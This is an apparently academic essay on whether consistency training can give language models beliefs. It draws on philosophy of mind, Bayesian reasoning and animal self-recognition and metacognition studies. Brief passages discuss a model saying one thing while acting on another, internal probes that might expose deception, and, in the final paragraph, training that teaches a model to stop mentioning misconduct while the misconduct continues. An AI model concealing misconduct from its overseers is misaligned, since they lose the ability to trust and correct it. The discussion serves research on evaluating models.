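A fuller test would start with three copies of one model: one trained for agreement, one trained only for accuracy, and one left alone. Researchers could use Smolin and Wilder's equation to check whether agreement training improves predictions about bets and costs not used in training, beyond what accuracy training alone achieves. They could also edit the internal activity that represents, say, the strength of a bridge, and see whether the model's warning and its choice of route change together in separate conversations. If only one changed, even though the edit was broad enough to affect either, that would suggest the model has separate habits for what it says and what it does.

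The researchers would also need to ask each copy the same questions several times. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when someone repeats a question, but that models fine-tuned on narrow tasks typically do so often. A copy that gives a different answer each time could appear to act against its statements only because both its statements and its actions are unstable.

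## Whether training can give a model beliefs

Before researchers can ask whether a trained route planner believes that a bridge is weak, they need to know what such a belief would consist of. Philosophers disagree about this, and on some of their answers training could create a belief quite easily. The simplest argument that it can has two premises:

1. To believe something is to be disposed to speak and act in line with it.
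2. Training can give a model such dispositions.

If both are true, training can give a model beliefs. A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, such as salt's tendency to dissolve in water.

The argument leaves open which belief the training creates. If a route-planning model calls a cracked bridge unsafe but sends trucks over it, the haulage firm could train it to change the warning, change the route, or keep both and add, "I route trucks regardless." After any of these changes, something the model says would predict its routes, but its beliefs about the bridge and about itself could depend on which change the firm chose.

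### Belief as whatever best predicts behavior

*Interpretationists* accept something close to the first premise. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition from Goldstein and Lederman's (2025) work on language models. On this definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if an observer can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

The idea has older roots in the work of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson argued that someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language must assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and that they largely fit together (Herrmann and Levinstein, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). A state that fitted with none of the speaker's other beliefs wouldn't count as a belief. In Dennett's version, described in McGeer's *Mind-making practices* (2015), an observer works out what a creature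 ought to believe in its situation, what it ought to want given its needs, and what it ought to do as a result. This is how people conclude that a squirrel ran up a tree because it feared a barking dog.

A belief leads to a particular action only in combination with desires. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) illustrates this point, which comes from Roderick Chisholm, with a man who believes his aunt will arrive at the railroad terminal in 25 minutes. He will tend to go there only if he wants to pick her up. Likewise, a planner that sends trucks over a weak bridge might believe the bridge is sound, or it might believe the bridge is weak and value only fast deliveries.

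Zawidzki (2026), in *What Is Mindshaping?*, calls this a problem of holism. Behavior depends on a network of thoughts and wants, so any finite set of observations fits infinitely many combinations of them. Further questions can rule some out. For example, a planner that valued only speed but believed a bridge was weak should quote a high price to insure a truck that crosses it.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

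Schwitzgebel's account is also close to the first premise, but it doesn't assume that believers are rational. To believe something is to match its *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of tendencies that people associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, look there when she wants a beer, offer it to guests, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if she finds none. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient for having the belief.

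Some of these tendencies concern conscious experience. Schwitzgebel quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom believing that ice is dangerously thin involves warning other skaters and skating warily, but also shuddering and imagining disasters. A planner can give warnings and choose cautious routes, but if it has no experiences, it can't match the rest of the stereotype. How closely it must match depends on the context and the judgment of whoever ascribes the belief, so the account doesn't settle whether a model without experiences could believe anything.

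A mismatch between statements and actions doesn't always count against a belief. Someone who is stingy with his beer may not offer any to guests, but he still believes he has some. Similarly, a planner may believe a bridge is weak but cross it because its instructions require the shortest route.

Someone who acts against a professed belief without an excuse may be in a state between believing and not believing. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, and criticizes a friend whose daughter uses drugs. But she becomes suspicious when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel denies that there is a hidden fact about what she really believes. She isn't 60% confident either, because she feels sure of one thing at lunch and of the opposite at night. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), he says the same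 of people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but often act as if they weren't. He adds that beliefs don't always follow from sincere judgments, and that many of the most morally important ones change only gradually and with effort.

### Belief as a state inside the model

Schwitzgebel calls his account superficial because it identifies belief with surface patterns. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) contrasts it with "deep" accounts, which identify belief with whatever inner feature causes those patterns. Anyone who holds a deep account rejects the first premise, because on that view dispositions are effects of a belief rather than the belief itself.

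Herrmann and Levinstein apply this approach to language models. They look for an internal state that marks a claim as true or false and that the model uses in working out what to write. They set four requirements, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the marks are mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer.
- *Coherence*: equivalent claims get the same mark, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".
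- *Uniformity*: one method of reading the marks works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the marks affect what the model does. If researchers edit the state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain.

None of these is enough alone. A probe that had identified true statements with over 80% accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not" to the test. Coherence is also too easy to satisfy. The claims that most Westerners believe may fit together about as well as the true ones do, so a coherent set of marks could reflect popular opinion rather than truth, and a model could earn a consistency reward in the same way.

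Herrmann and Levinstein give practical reasons for looking for beliefs in a model's internal activity. Researchers can examine and edit that activity in detail, whereas behavior reveals little because a model can't receive a payout from a bet and doesn't make long-term plans. The point about planning is weaker now that models work as agents on long tasks. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that the internal methods are too fragile to find beliefs, and that researchers should ground beliefs in behavior. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider both internal representations and dispositions to act.

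### Belief and keeping one's word

McGeer argues that explaining people by their beliefs and desires is mainly a way of making minds, rather than a way of finding out what is already in them, as people usually think. She compares it to chess. A beginner learns to shape her play to the rules and strategies of the game, which also makes her moves intelligible to other players. If her opponent makes a nonsensical move, she concludes that one of them has made a mistake, rather than trying to work out which other rules he might be following.

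People likewise demand that a hypocrite explain himself or change. If they only wanted to predict his behavior, they could quietly revise their view of what he believes. On McGeer's account, a competent adult can bring her words and actions into agreement by changing either one. She needn't do this perfectly, but she needs a minimum of skill and a readiness to learn when others correct her.

McGeer allows that other animals act on beliefs in Dennett's sense, but she says they blindly comply with norms of rationality, while people can also state those norms, argue about them and regulate themselves by them. Zawidzki calls the process by which people form one another's minds *mindshaping*. It begins at birth and works through imitation, teaching, social norms and the stories people tell about themselves. It makes people more alike, so they can interpret one another without considering every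 possible combination of thoughts.

Zawidzki acknowledges that it is difficult to explain how people could shape one another to meet expectations before they could read one another's minds. Peters (2018) argues in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading* that the two abilities depend on each other. Consistency training similarly depends on interpretation, since a grader must interpret a planner's warning and its route before it can reward the planner for matching the route to the warning.

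Rewarding a planner for agreement doesn't ensure that it regulates itself, though. It might comply blindly. It would come closer to McGeer's picture if it responded to someone pointing out a conflict between its warning and its route by correcting one of them or giving a good reason for the conflict. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an AI system can be accountable for its actions if its commitments to the relevant norms are strong enough.

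### What the planner believes after each repair

The table applies the four accounts to the planner that warned about a cracked bridge and crossed it anyway.

| Account | Trained to call the bridge safe | Trained to take the ring road | Trained to say "I route trucks regardless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationist | Believes the bridge is safe, if this predicts its other outputs | Believes the bridge is weak | Believes the bridge is weak but values something else more |
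| Dispositional | Believes the bridge is safe, if enough other tendencies change too | Believes the bridge is weak, given a close enough match | In between about the bridge, with a clear belief about itself |
| Representational | Believes the bridge is safe only if an internal state has changed | Believes the bridge is weak if an internal state guides the route | Same state about the bridge, perhaps a new one about itself |
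| Regulative | Has matched its words to its deeds against the evidence | Has matched its deeds to its words | Has reported the conflict without resolving it |

The planner that now calls the bridge safe is the hardest to judge, because training may have changed little more than that one statement. If it still charges extra to insure trucks on the bridge, an interpretationist should conclude that it believes the bridge is weak and has learned to say otherwise. Herrmann and Levinstein would look for an internal state that still marks the bridge as weak, and they hope such measurements could expose deception. If everything has changed, including the insurance price, the planner has a false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement allows this, because it requires the model's marks to be accurate on settled questions in general, not on every claim.

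All four accounts allow that the planner that now chooses the ring road may believe the bridge is weak, but they differ on what the training contributed. For Schwitzgebel, the new route fills in a missing part of the stereotype, which helps turn an in-between case into a belief. On a representational account, the belief may have existed all along and produced the warnings without affecting the routes, in which case training made it affect the routes too. Training could instead have taught the planner to avoid one road without connecting that habit to the bridge's strength.

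The planner that admits it routes trucks over the bridge anyway has learned something about itself, but its view of the bridge may not have changed. An interpretationist has to find a desire that makes the crossing rational, such as a preference for speed. McGeer would object to this remedy, since she writes that someone whose words and deeds don't match should adjust their thought and behavior rather than track their own mental states more accurately. The admission is still useful to the firm, because a manager who reads it knows to stop the trucks.

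The repairs also affect whether an older self-description, such as "I never send trucks over weak bridges", is true. A planner that uses the ring road makes it true, while one that calls the cracked bridge safe could keep repeating it falsely without contradicting itself.

### A machine with every answer stored

Even a perfect set of dispositions may not be enough for belief. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies all make sense. When a user types a sentence, a machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further sentence from the user, it does the same with the stored conversations that begin with all the lines so far.

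The machine would reply sensibly to anything the user might type. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. By intelligence he means having thought or reason, and something without thought presumably has no beliefs either. A haulage firm could in principle build a planner like this, with a stored warning and a matching route for every possible query. The planner would satisfy the first premise completely but, if Block is right, would have no beliefs about the bridge.

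Nobody could build the machine in practice. Block considers a rough estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words. With 100 sentences in an hour, the number of possible conversations is:

$$(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$$

That is more than the number of particles in the universe. But the first premise is a claim about what belief is, and Block argues that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

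A defender of trained models can reply that no finite training determines every response in advance. Self-CTRL's safety training covered only a few hundred requests, so the model had no stored answer to any other request and had to produce one. Block accepts that this kind of difference between stored and produced answers matters, and that if engineers gave a machine general abilities to learn and solve problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own.

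Anyone who makes this reply must abandon the first premise, because the reply depends on how the model produces its responses. Block makes the same point against a proposal to define intelligence as responding sensibly without an unmanageably large search, since that definition already includes a condition on inner processes. The reply also does not show that a trained model's processes are of the right kind. Block suggests that a machine with some stored conversations and simple tricks might talk as well as most people. A planner with separate habits for warnings and routes might be similar.

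Others reject Block's verdict or his explanation of it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behavior instead of its inner processes. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines replacing a person's brain with a computer that looks up every response in a vast set of spreadsheets, and he accepts that such a machine would have beliefs. He argues that beliefs are the features of a brain that directly cause the behavior people take as a sign of belief. In his view, these features are the ways the brain's outputs depend on its inputs, which the spreadsheets reproduce exactly. Pelczar recognizes that a critic can answer that beliefs are the inner workings that produce this dependence.

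Block's example is a persuasive objection to the view that belief consists only of dispositions. But it rules out only one way of producing those dispositions, and Block allows that Martians with very different inner workings could be as intelligent as people.

### Whether a disposition's origin matters

Even if the replies of Block's machine belong to its programmers, a trained model's beliefs needn't belong to its trainers, because human beliefs have a history of training too. Block says that people's intelligence is their own even if it is mainly the work of their parents, and on Zawidzki's account the shaping continues throughout life. Block's machine is different because it only retrieves replies. If it makes a pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block allows that the stored conversations could instead come into existence by themselves, but the machine would still lack intelligence.

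Pelczar doubts that it matters whether someone wrote the responses in advance. If a demon had written down in a notebook, before a person was born, every way her brain could ever respond, she would obviously still have a mind. Pelczar then imagines that her brain can't move from one state to the next by itself, so the demon moves it by following the notebook. He thinks she would keep all her beliefs, but this is much less obvious, because the demon is now doing work that her brain used to do.

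The goal of the training doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs either. Some skeptics argue that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) calls arguments like this, which appeal to a system's mechanism, "architectural debunking arguments". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how it reaches that goal. Evolution favored reproduction, yet people came to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model trained only to make its statements and actions agree could form a belief because it helps earn the reward.

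Training can still influence what a disposition responds to. A parent who corrects a child about a bridge usually knows something about the bridge, so the correction can reflect the bridge's condition. A reward based only on whether the planner's warning and route agree is the same whether the bridge is sound or cracked, so it doesn't train the planner to change both when an engineer's report changes. McGeer's norms include rules about what it is appropriate to believe given the evidence, and a planner that ignored the report would break them even if its words and routes always matched.

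### Agreement that ends where the training did

The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a belief involves an open-ended set of tendencies and training rewards only some of them. Even behavior that matches a belief may not reflect the right disposition. In Pelczar's example, an atheist playing a religious believer on stage acts as a believer would, but he would deny the belief offstage.

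Suppose a firm trains its planning model so that its warnings and truck routes match. The model now warns that a certain bridge is weak and routes trucks around it, but when it prices insurance or plans a coach tour, it treats the bridge as sound. The four accounts differ on whether the model believes the bridge is weak.

For an interpretationist, the answer depends on how much behavior the belief has to predict. The belief that the bridge is weak predicts the planner's truck routes but not its coach tours. One option is to ascribe the belief to something narrower than the whole model. Smolin and Wilder mention several candidates, including a single running copy with its own context and the model while it plays a particular persona. The planner might then hold this belief only in its role as a truck dispatcher.

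Schwitzgebel calls a human version of this *modularized believing*. A driver may know exactly when and how far to turn the wheel to enter her driveway but be unable to describe it. Once someone has described which tendencies the planner has and lacks, nothing more can be discovered about what it really believes. A firm that runs only trucks could reasonably say that the planner believes the bridge is weak, but a coach company should not.

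On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, there may still be a fact to discover about how the planner represents the bridge. The planner might have no uniform representation of the bridge's condition, and so track the truth piecemeal without a single belief-like state. Or it might represent the bridge as weak throughout but fail to use that representation when planning coach tours. Piecemeal tracking is a real possibility, since Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence that models encode truth differently even for positive and negative statements about cities.

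McGeer's account focuses on how the planner responds when someone points out that the coach tour crosses the bridge. If the planner changes the tour and treats the bridge as weak when it plans the next one, it made an ordinary mistake, the kind competent people make and correct. If it apologizes and then sends another coach across, it has learned to match its warnings to its truck routes, but not to keep its word.

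## Whether trained agreement is still evidence of belief

A haulage firm can easily check whether a route planner's routes match its warnings about bridges. A match is a reason to think the planner believes its warnings if nobody trained it to make the two agree. But if the firm rewarded the planner when they agreed, they might agree whether or not the planner had any beliefs about bridges.

### How much a match shows

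An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only so far as it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Let *B* be the hypothesis that the planner has beliefs about bridges, and let *E* be the observation that its warnings and routes agree. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives:

$$\frac{P(B\mid E)}{P(\lnot B\mid E)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(\lnot B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid B)}{P(E\mid\lnot B)}$$

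The left side is the odds that the planner has beliefs, given the observation (¬*B* means that *B* is false). The first fraction on the right is the odds before the observation, and the second is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a planner has beliefs. Before any training for agreement, the planner's routes might match its warnings with a probability of 0.8 if it has beliefs, since it could sometimes have an unstated reason to cross a bridge it warned was weak, and 0.2 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing a match raises the probability that the planner has beliefs from 0.5 to 0.8.

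Now suppose the firm trains the planner directly for agreement. The statements of a planner with beliefs would then match its actions with a probability of 0.98, and those of a planner without beliefs with a probability of 0.95. The likelihood ratio is only 1.03, so seeing a match raises the probability of belief from 0.5 to 0.51.

A held-out test can provide the evidence of belief that trained agreement no longer does. Suppose the training never involved insurance, and the firm now checks whether the planner charges more to insure a coach on the bridges it calls weak. A planner with beliefs might pass with a probability of 0.6, and one without them with a probability of 0.15.

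| Observation | Probability with beliefs | Probability without | Likelihood ratio | Probability of belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before training | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Agreement after training | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| Agreement after training, then a pass on the held-out test | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Agreement after training, then a fail on the held-out test | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

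In the last two rows, the probabilities and ratios are for the held-out test alone.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Agreement after training is such weak evidence of belief here because the training works almost as well on a planner without beliefs. If it worked on only half of such planners, the likelihood ratio would be about 2, and agreement would raise the probability of belief to 0.66. The held-out test is informative because a planner without beliefs would usually fail it. If the insurance question were so similar to the training that half of such planners passed, a pass would raise the probability only from 0.51 to 0.55.

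The even odds are also an assumption. A firm usually trains a planner because its warnings and routes conflict, and by the figures in the first row, that conflict should already have lowered the probability of belief to 0.2. Agreement after training would leave it at about 0.2. However, the training may have given the planner beliefs it lacked. An observer who thinks this likely could start at 0.7, but agreement would raise that only to 0.71. Nearly all of the observer's confidence would come from a view about what such training does.

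If belief is a broad pattern of behavior, as some accounts hold, then agreement between a model's statements and actions is part of the belief as well as a sign of it. But an observer still needs to know whether the model shows the rest of the pattern, and agreement produced by training is poor evidence that it does.

### Signs that a system has learned to show

Philosophers have made a related argument about whether AI systems are sentient, or able to have feelings such as pain or pleasure. In an essay carried by YFile (2023), a news site of York University in Canada, Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe the *gaming problem*, in which a system that isn't sentient draws on human-generated training data to mimic behavior likely to persuade people that it is. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. Andrews and Birch don't rule out sentient machines. They argue that if a computer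 reproduced the organization of a biological brain, being made of silicon instead of carbon would be a poor reason to deny it precautions. But language models work quite differently, by finding patterns in vast amounts of human writing.

Birch says in Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* that a system may show signs of sentience either because it is sentient or because it has learned how to persuade people. The article was written after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine suggested that one of the company's language models might have feelings.

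*The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2024) compares AI systems with aliens. It argues that people should assume by default that aliens who behave in sophisticated ways are conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to have consciousness when similar beings elsewhere had none. This default doesn't extend to "consciousness mimics", systems designed to copy the superficial features that people associate with consciousness.

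Their idea of a mimic comes from evolutionary biology. In *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), Schwitzgebel explains that a mimic has a superficial feature that evolution selected, or a designer chose, to resemble a superficial feature of something else. Some snakes look like rattlesnakes, which discourages predators, and people make rubber rattlesnakes. Schwitzgebel writes in *The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024) that anyone who sees what looks like a rattlesnake can normally assume that it is one, unless there is reason to think that mimics are common.

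These arguments give reasons for doubt, but they don't prove that any system lacks feelings. Birch recommends looking for deeper features of a system's architecture, which he thinks the system couldn't game. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to one of his later essays, agrees that gaming threatens to destroy the value of behavioral evidence, but sees some prospect of solving the problem and preserving that value.

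Both arguments are about sentience or consciousness and apply only partly to belief. The competing explanation still applies, because a consistency reward selects directly for agreement and so can explain it without belief. Imitation could produce some agreement even without such a reward, because the people in a model's training text often do what they say. The probability of agreement in a language model without beliefs may therefore be higher than 0.2. If it were 0.5, even unrewarded agreement would raise the probability of belief only to 0.62.

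Behavior is more closely tied to belief than to feeling. A system could conceivably act in every way as if it were in pain and feel nothing. On some accounts of belief, a planner would believe that a bridge was weak if it gave warnings, chose routes, set prices and changed its mind exactly as if the bridge were weak. Even on accounts that require more, a belief should have many consequences that an observer can check, and training is unlikely to have rewarded all of them.

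Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) also limit their argument to AI built on mimicry. They say mimics that began to evolve independently of the species they resembled would be an intermediate case. A model that first learned from human text and then practiced thousands of tasks by trial and error may be a similar case.

### Teaching pigeons to pass a mirror test

Psychologists faced the same problem with animals decades earlier. In 1970, Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees ten days with a mirror, then anesthetized them and put odorless dye on one brow and the opposite ear, where they couldn't see it. After waking, they ignored the marks until he brought the mirror back. Then they used their reflections to touch the marks, and often inspected and sniffed their fingers afterward. Macaque monkeys in the same test never touched the marks. Gallup concluded that the chimpanzees recognized themselves and the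 monkeys didn't.

*On Pigeons and People* (Epstein, 1981) describes how Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to do something similar in 10 to 15 hours. They taught two skills separately. Without a mirror, a pigeon earned food for pecking blue dots stuck to parts of its body that it could see. With a mirror and no dots on its body, it earned food for facing the mirror and then turning to peck the place on the wall where a blue dot had briefly flashed.

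The researchers stuck a dot on the pigeon's breast and fitted a white bib that covered the dot whenever the bird lowered its head. None of the three birds pecked at the dot while the mirror was covered. When the mirror was uncovered, a bird started moving its head toward the right place on the bib within seconds. One kept this up for more than six minutes, although it received no food.

Epstein concludes that "self-concept" is an unhelpful category that distracts researchers from the experiences that produce the behavior. He mentions that others might instead conclude that the test is a bad measure of self-awareness, or that pigeons are self-aware too. He adds that Gallup's chimpanzees must have learned both skills before the test.

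The pigeons' test was held out in the usual sense, since no bird had seen a mirror while it had a dot on its body. Passing it is still weak evidence of self-awareness, because a bird could do so by combining two skills it had learned for food. Similarly, if a firm trains a route planner to match its warnings to its truck routes, and its truck routes to its insurance prices, the planner's warnings will probably match its insurance prices too. A planner without beliefs could easily pass a test of that match, even though it was never trained on that pairing.

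Another of Epstein's experiments tested what the birds' behavior depended on. Two pigeons had learned to cooperate. One looked behind a curtain at a hidden color and pecked the matching letter, and the other used the letter to choose the color. After each bird had learned both jobs, the researchers put it alone in the chamber. Within about 20 minutes, it was checking the color and pecking the letter to light it up. It then walked to the other side and looked back at the letter before pecking the right color, though it could have skipped the letter. When the researchers removed the curtain, which made the task easy, the birds stopped pecking the letters. The birds started again when the researchers put the curtain back or added a delay. They seemed to use the letters as reminders only when they needed them. A fixed chain of habits wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, though Epstein still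 explains it by what the birds had learned.

### Teaching monkeys to pass it

Rhesus monkeys don't normally pass Gallup's mirror test. In 2015, Chang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that they could learn to. The researchers restrained each monkey in front of a mirror, aimed an irritating laser at its face and gave it food for touching the spot. According to Scientific American, five of seven monkeys passed a version of the test after 12 to 38 days. Gong Neng, who led the team, said that monkeys have the neural "hardware" for self-recognition but need training to acquire the "software".

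Chang's monkeys learned over thousands of trials to touch marks for food. Anderson and Gallup, in *Mirror self-recognition*, call the result "a trained simulation of self-recognition". They compare it to teaching someone the answers to an intelligence test, which raises the score but not the person's intelligence. In his own experiment, Gallup had made sure that his chimpanzees didn't know they had marks.

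Anderson and Gallup's strongest evidence is that the trained monkeys touched laser spots on the cage wall as well as spots on parts of their bodies they could see directly. This suggests they treated their bodies as one more surface where touching a spot earned food. Chang's team also reported that some monkeys used mirrors in their cages to explore parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. Anderson and Gallup reply that the videos show simple, repetitive acts such as hair-pulling, while chimpanzees make faces and inspect the insides of their mouths.

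Anderson and Gallup propose further tests, based on how else an animal should behave if it really recognizes itself. One is to take the mirror away for a few days, because macaques that have grown used to a mirror often treat their reflection as a strange monkey again after such a break. In another, an animal has to find food behind a barrier by watching its own hand in a mirror. Chimpanzees do this easily, but untrained rhesus monkeys have threatened the hand as if it belonged to another monkey. Anderson and Gallup also associate consolation, empathy and some other abilities with a sense of self, so they ask whether the trained monkeys show more of these.

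In *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys after learning precise visual-proprioceptive association* (2017), Chang and colleagues changed the training. The monkeys learned to touch a laser spot on a board beside them that they could see only in the mirror, and the training never used their faces. After several weeks, the researchers shone the laser on the monkeys' faces. All three monkeys touched the right place and then passed the standard test. Unlike untrained monkeys, they also used mirrors in their home cages to look at hidden parts of their bodies.

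This is better evidence than the first study provided, but a learned skill could still explain part of it. A monkey that has learned to reach for the real position of a spot it sees in a mirror can apply that skill to its own face without recognizing the face as its own. The exploration in the home cages is harder to explain this way, because it went well beyond touching spots. The researchers conclude that untrained monkeys may fail the test because they can't link what they see in a mirror to their own movements, rather than because they lack a sense of their own bodies. Liu, Liu and Huang (2017), in *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys*, similarly point out that the test can show that an animal recognizes itself but can't easily show that it doesn't.

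A later experiment removed the food reward as well. In *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*, an experimenter gently touched a Japanese macaque and moved her limbs while she sat in front of a full-length mirror, and never rewarded her for touching herself. After two weeks, she touched laser spots on her body that she could see only in the mirror and groomed areas she couldn't see directly, though this was just one animal.

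Success on one new test also doesn't guarantee success on a very similar one. Anderson and Gallup describe a gorilla named Mopie, who learned to trade stickers for food. After looking in a mirror, he found a sticker on his head, removed it and traded it. When researchers replaced the stickers with laser spots, he touched one below his chin, visible only in the mirror, but didn't respond to one on his head.

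### Betting on an answer

Studies of animals' confidence are an even closer parallel to consistency training, because they test whether an animal judges its answer by its own uncertainty or by a cue it has learned. Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* reviews such studies.

Hampton's first example is a dolphin that had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip to an easy trial. The dolphin mostly used the third paddle for tones close to 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes. It may have felt unsure or learned that tones in that range seldom led to food. Hampton suggests moving the task to a new range, with a boundary at 3,100 hertz. A dolphin that could sense its own uncertainty should skip the hard trials there at once, while one that had learned about particular tones would have to learn which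 new tones to skip.

*Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006) reports a test of this kind with rhesus monkeys. After each answer, and before learning whether it was right, a monkey bet either a few or many video tokens, which it could later exchange for food. The monkeys first learned to bet on tasks that involved judging what they saw. On a new task of that type, and then on a memory task, they immediately bet more on their right answers than on their wrong ones.

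The transfer rules out cues that belonged to the original pictures, but Hampton points out that answering time was available as a cue in every task. Monkeys take longer to answer when they are wrong, and they made smaller bets after slow answers. A monkey could therefore have learned to bet little whenever it had been slow. In one of Hampton's own experiments, monkeys had to accept or decline a memory test before they saw it, so they had no answering time to go by. They declined more often after longer delays, and nearly always when the researchers had given them nothing to remember. Hampton considers introspection the most likely explanation, but only tentatively, because he reached it by excluding the alternatives he could think of.

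Later research suggests that monkeys rely on more than speed. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, describes an experiment in which monkeys used their reaction times as a cue only when researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. The review also reports that monkeys' confidence judgments were more consistent within a task than between memory and perception tasks, so monkeys may have several narrow abilities instead of one general one.

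Other researchers avoid the problem by testing animals they haven't trained. In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, 120 monkeys each made a single decision after a person appeared to hide food in a tube. Monkeys that had seen where the food went tended to search there, while those whose view was blocked tended to look first from a spot where they could check both possible hiding places. Researchers can't do quite the same with a language model, because training shapes everything it does. They can only choose tests far from what the training rewarded.

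These experiments also show why testing on a new task isn't enough by itself. Suppose a planner warns about and avoids every bridge whose record mentions an inspection. Its warnings and routes will agree on a thousand new bridges if their records follow the same format. To rule out the possibility that a cue like this produces the agreement, a researcher has to identify the cue and change it.

### How training could strengthen the case

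Training for agreement might also make a model more likely to have beliefs. The simplest way to make a planner's many kinds of output agree may be to base them all on a single estimate of each bridge's strength.

Suppose a model has to learn ten kinds of output, including warnings, truck routes and insurance prices, for each of 1,000 bridges. If it learns each response separately, it has to store 10,000 responses. If it stores one estimate for each bridge and ten rules for using the estimates, it needs only 1,010 items. With two kinds of output, the numbers are 2,000 and 1,002, so the advantage of a shared estimate grows as training covers more kinds of output.

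The firm could check for such an estimate by adding an eleventh kind of output, such as a toll that depends on a bridge's strength. It would teach the planner the tolls for ten bridges and ask for the other 990. A planner with shared estimates would need to learn only one new rule, while a planner with separate habits would have no basis for most of its answers. Self-CTRL gives a small example of such transfer with the coins it held out of training.

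On this view, the trained agreement is still weak evidence, but the training has raised the odds that a shared state exists, and wide transfer would reveal it. The argument is only plausible, because training doesn't always find the most compact solution and a large model has room for many separate habits. A shared state also saves no storage if every prompt describes the bridge, since the planner then needn't store anything about it.

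The argument would be weaker if models trained on many pairings transferred no further than models trained on a few, or if changing what a model says about a bridge left its untrained outputs the same. Sun and colleagues' weather task is some evidence against the argument, since rewarding a model for acting on its stated probabilities made its actions and stated probabilities agree less in separate conversations. But that training used only one pairing, and a model may need many to form a shared state.

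### Tests that keep their value

The most useful tests are ones that a model without beliefs would probably fail even after training for agreement. A test can meet this standard by comparing two outputs whose agreement the training didn't reward, as long as the model can't get from one to the other through pairs that the training did reward, and the researchers have changed the cues that the training made useful.

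Several such tests can add up to strong evidence, but only if they differ enough from one another. If a planner passed three independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability that it has beliefs would rise from 0.51 to more than 0.98. If the second test were nearly a copy of the first, a planner that had passed the first might pass the second with probability 0.95 if it had beliefs and 0.9 if it didn't. The second pass would raise the probability of belief only from 0.80 to 0.81.

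Changing the stakes tests whether a model can keep its statement the same while its action changes. Suppose a planner gives a bridge a 1% chance of failing under a driverless truck, and crossing it saves $1,000. If the truck is worth $50,000, the expected loss is $500, so crossing is worthwhile. If the truck also carries a machine worth $2 million, the expected loss is $20,500, and the planner should take the ring road instead. In both cases, it should still put the risk at 1%. A planner that had learned only to pair warnings with detours might start calling the bridge dangerous when the cargo became valuable. Smolin and Wilder's bets and costs rely on the same principle.

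Failing this test wouldn't prove that a planner had no beliefs, since animals don't respond consistently to stakes either. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, some monkeys made fewer unnecessary checks for food when checking took more effort, and others checked more when the food was better. Only one monkey did both.

If a model's statements and actions come from the same belief, relevant new information should change both. For example, a report that engineers have reinforced a bridge should change what the model says and does about the bridge's safety, but a report that a crew has repainted it should not. Separate habits of speaking and acting could each respond to the word "reinforced", so the test should use a report that requires some inference. The report could say that a steelmaker has recalled the beams it sold in 1987, when the bridge's record shows that the bridge contains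 those beams.

An observer also needs records of what the training rewarded and penalized. Penalizing what a model says in its reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning misconduct while the misconduct continues. Without records, an observer who sees no mention of misconduct in the reasoning can't tell whether the model behaves better or was penalized for admitting misconduct.

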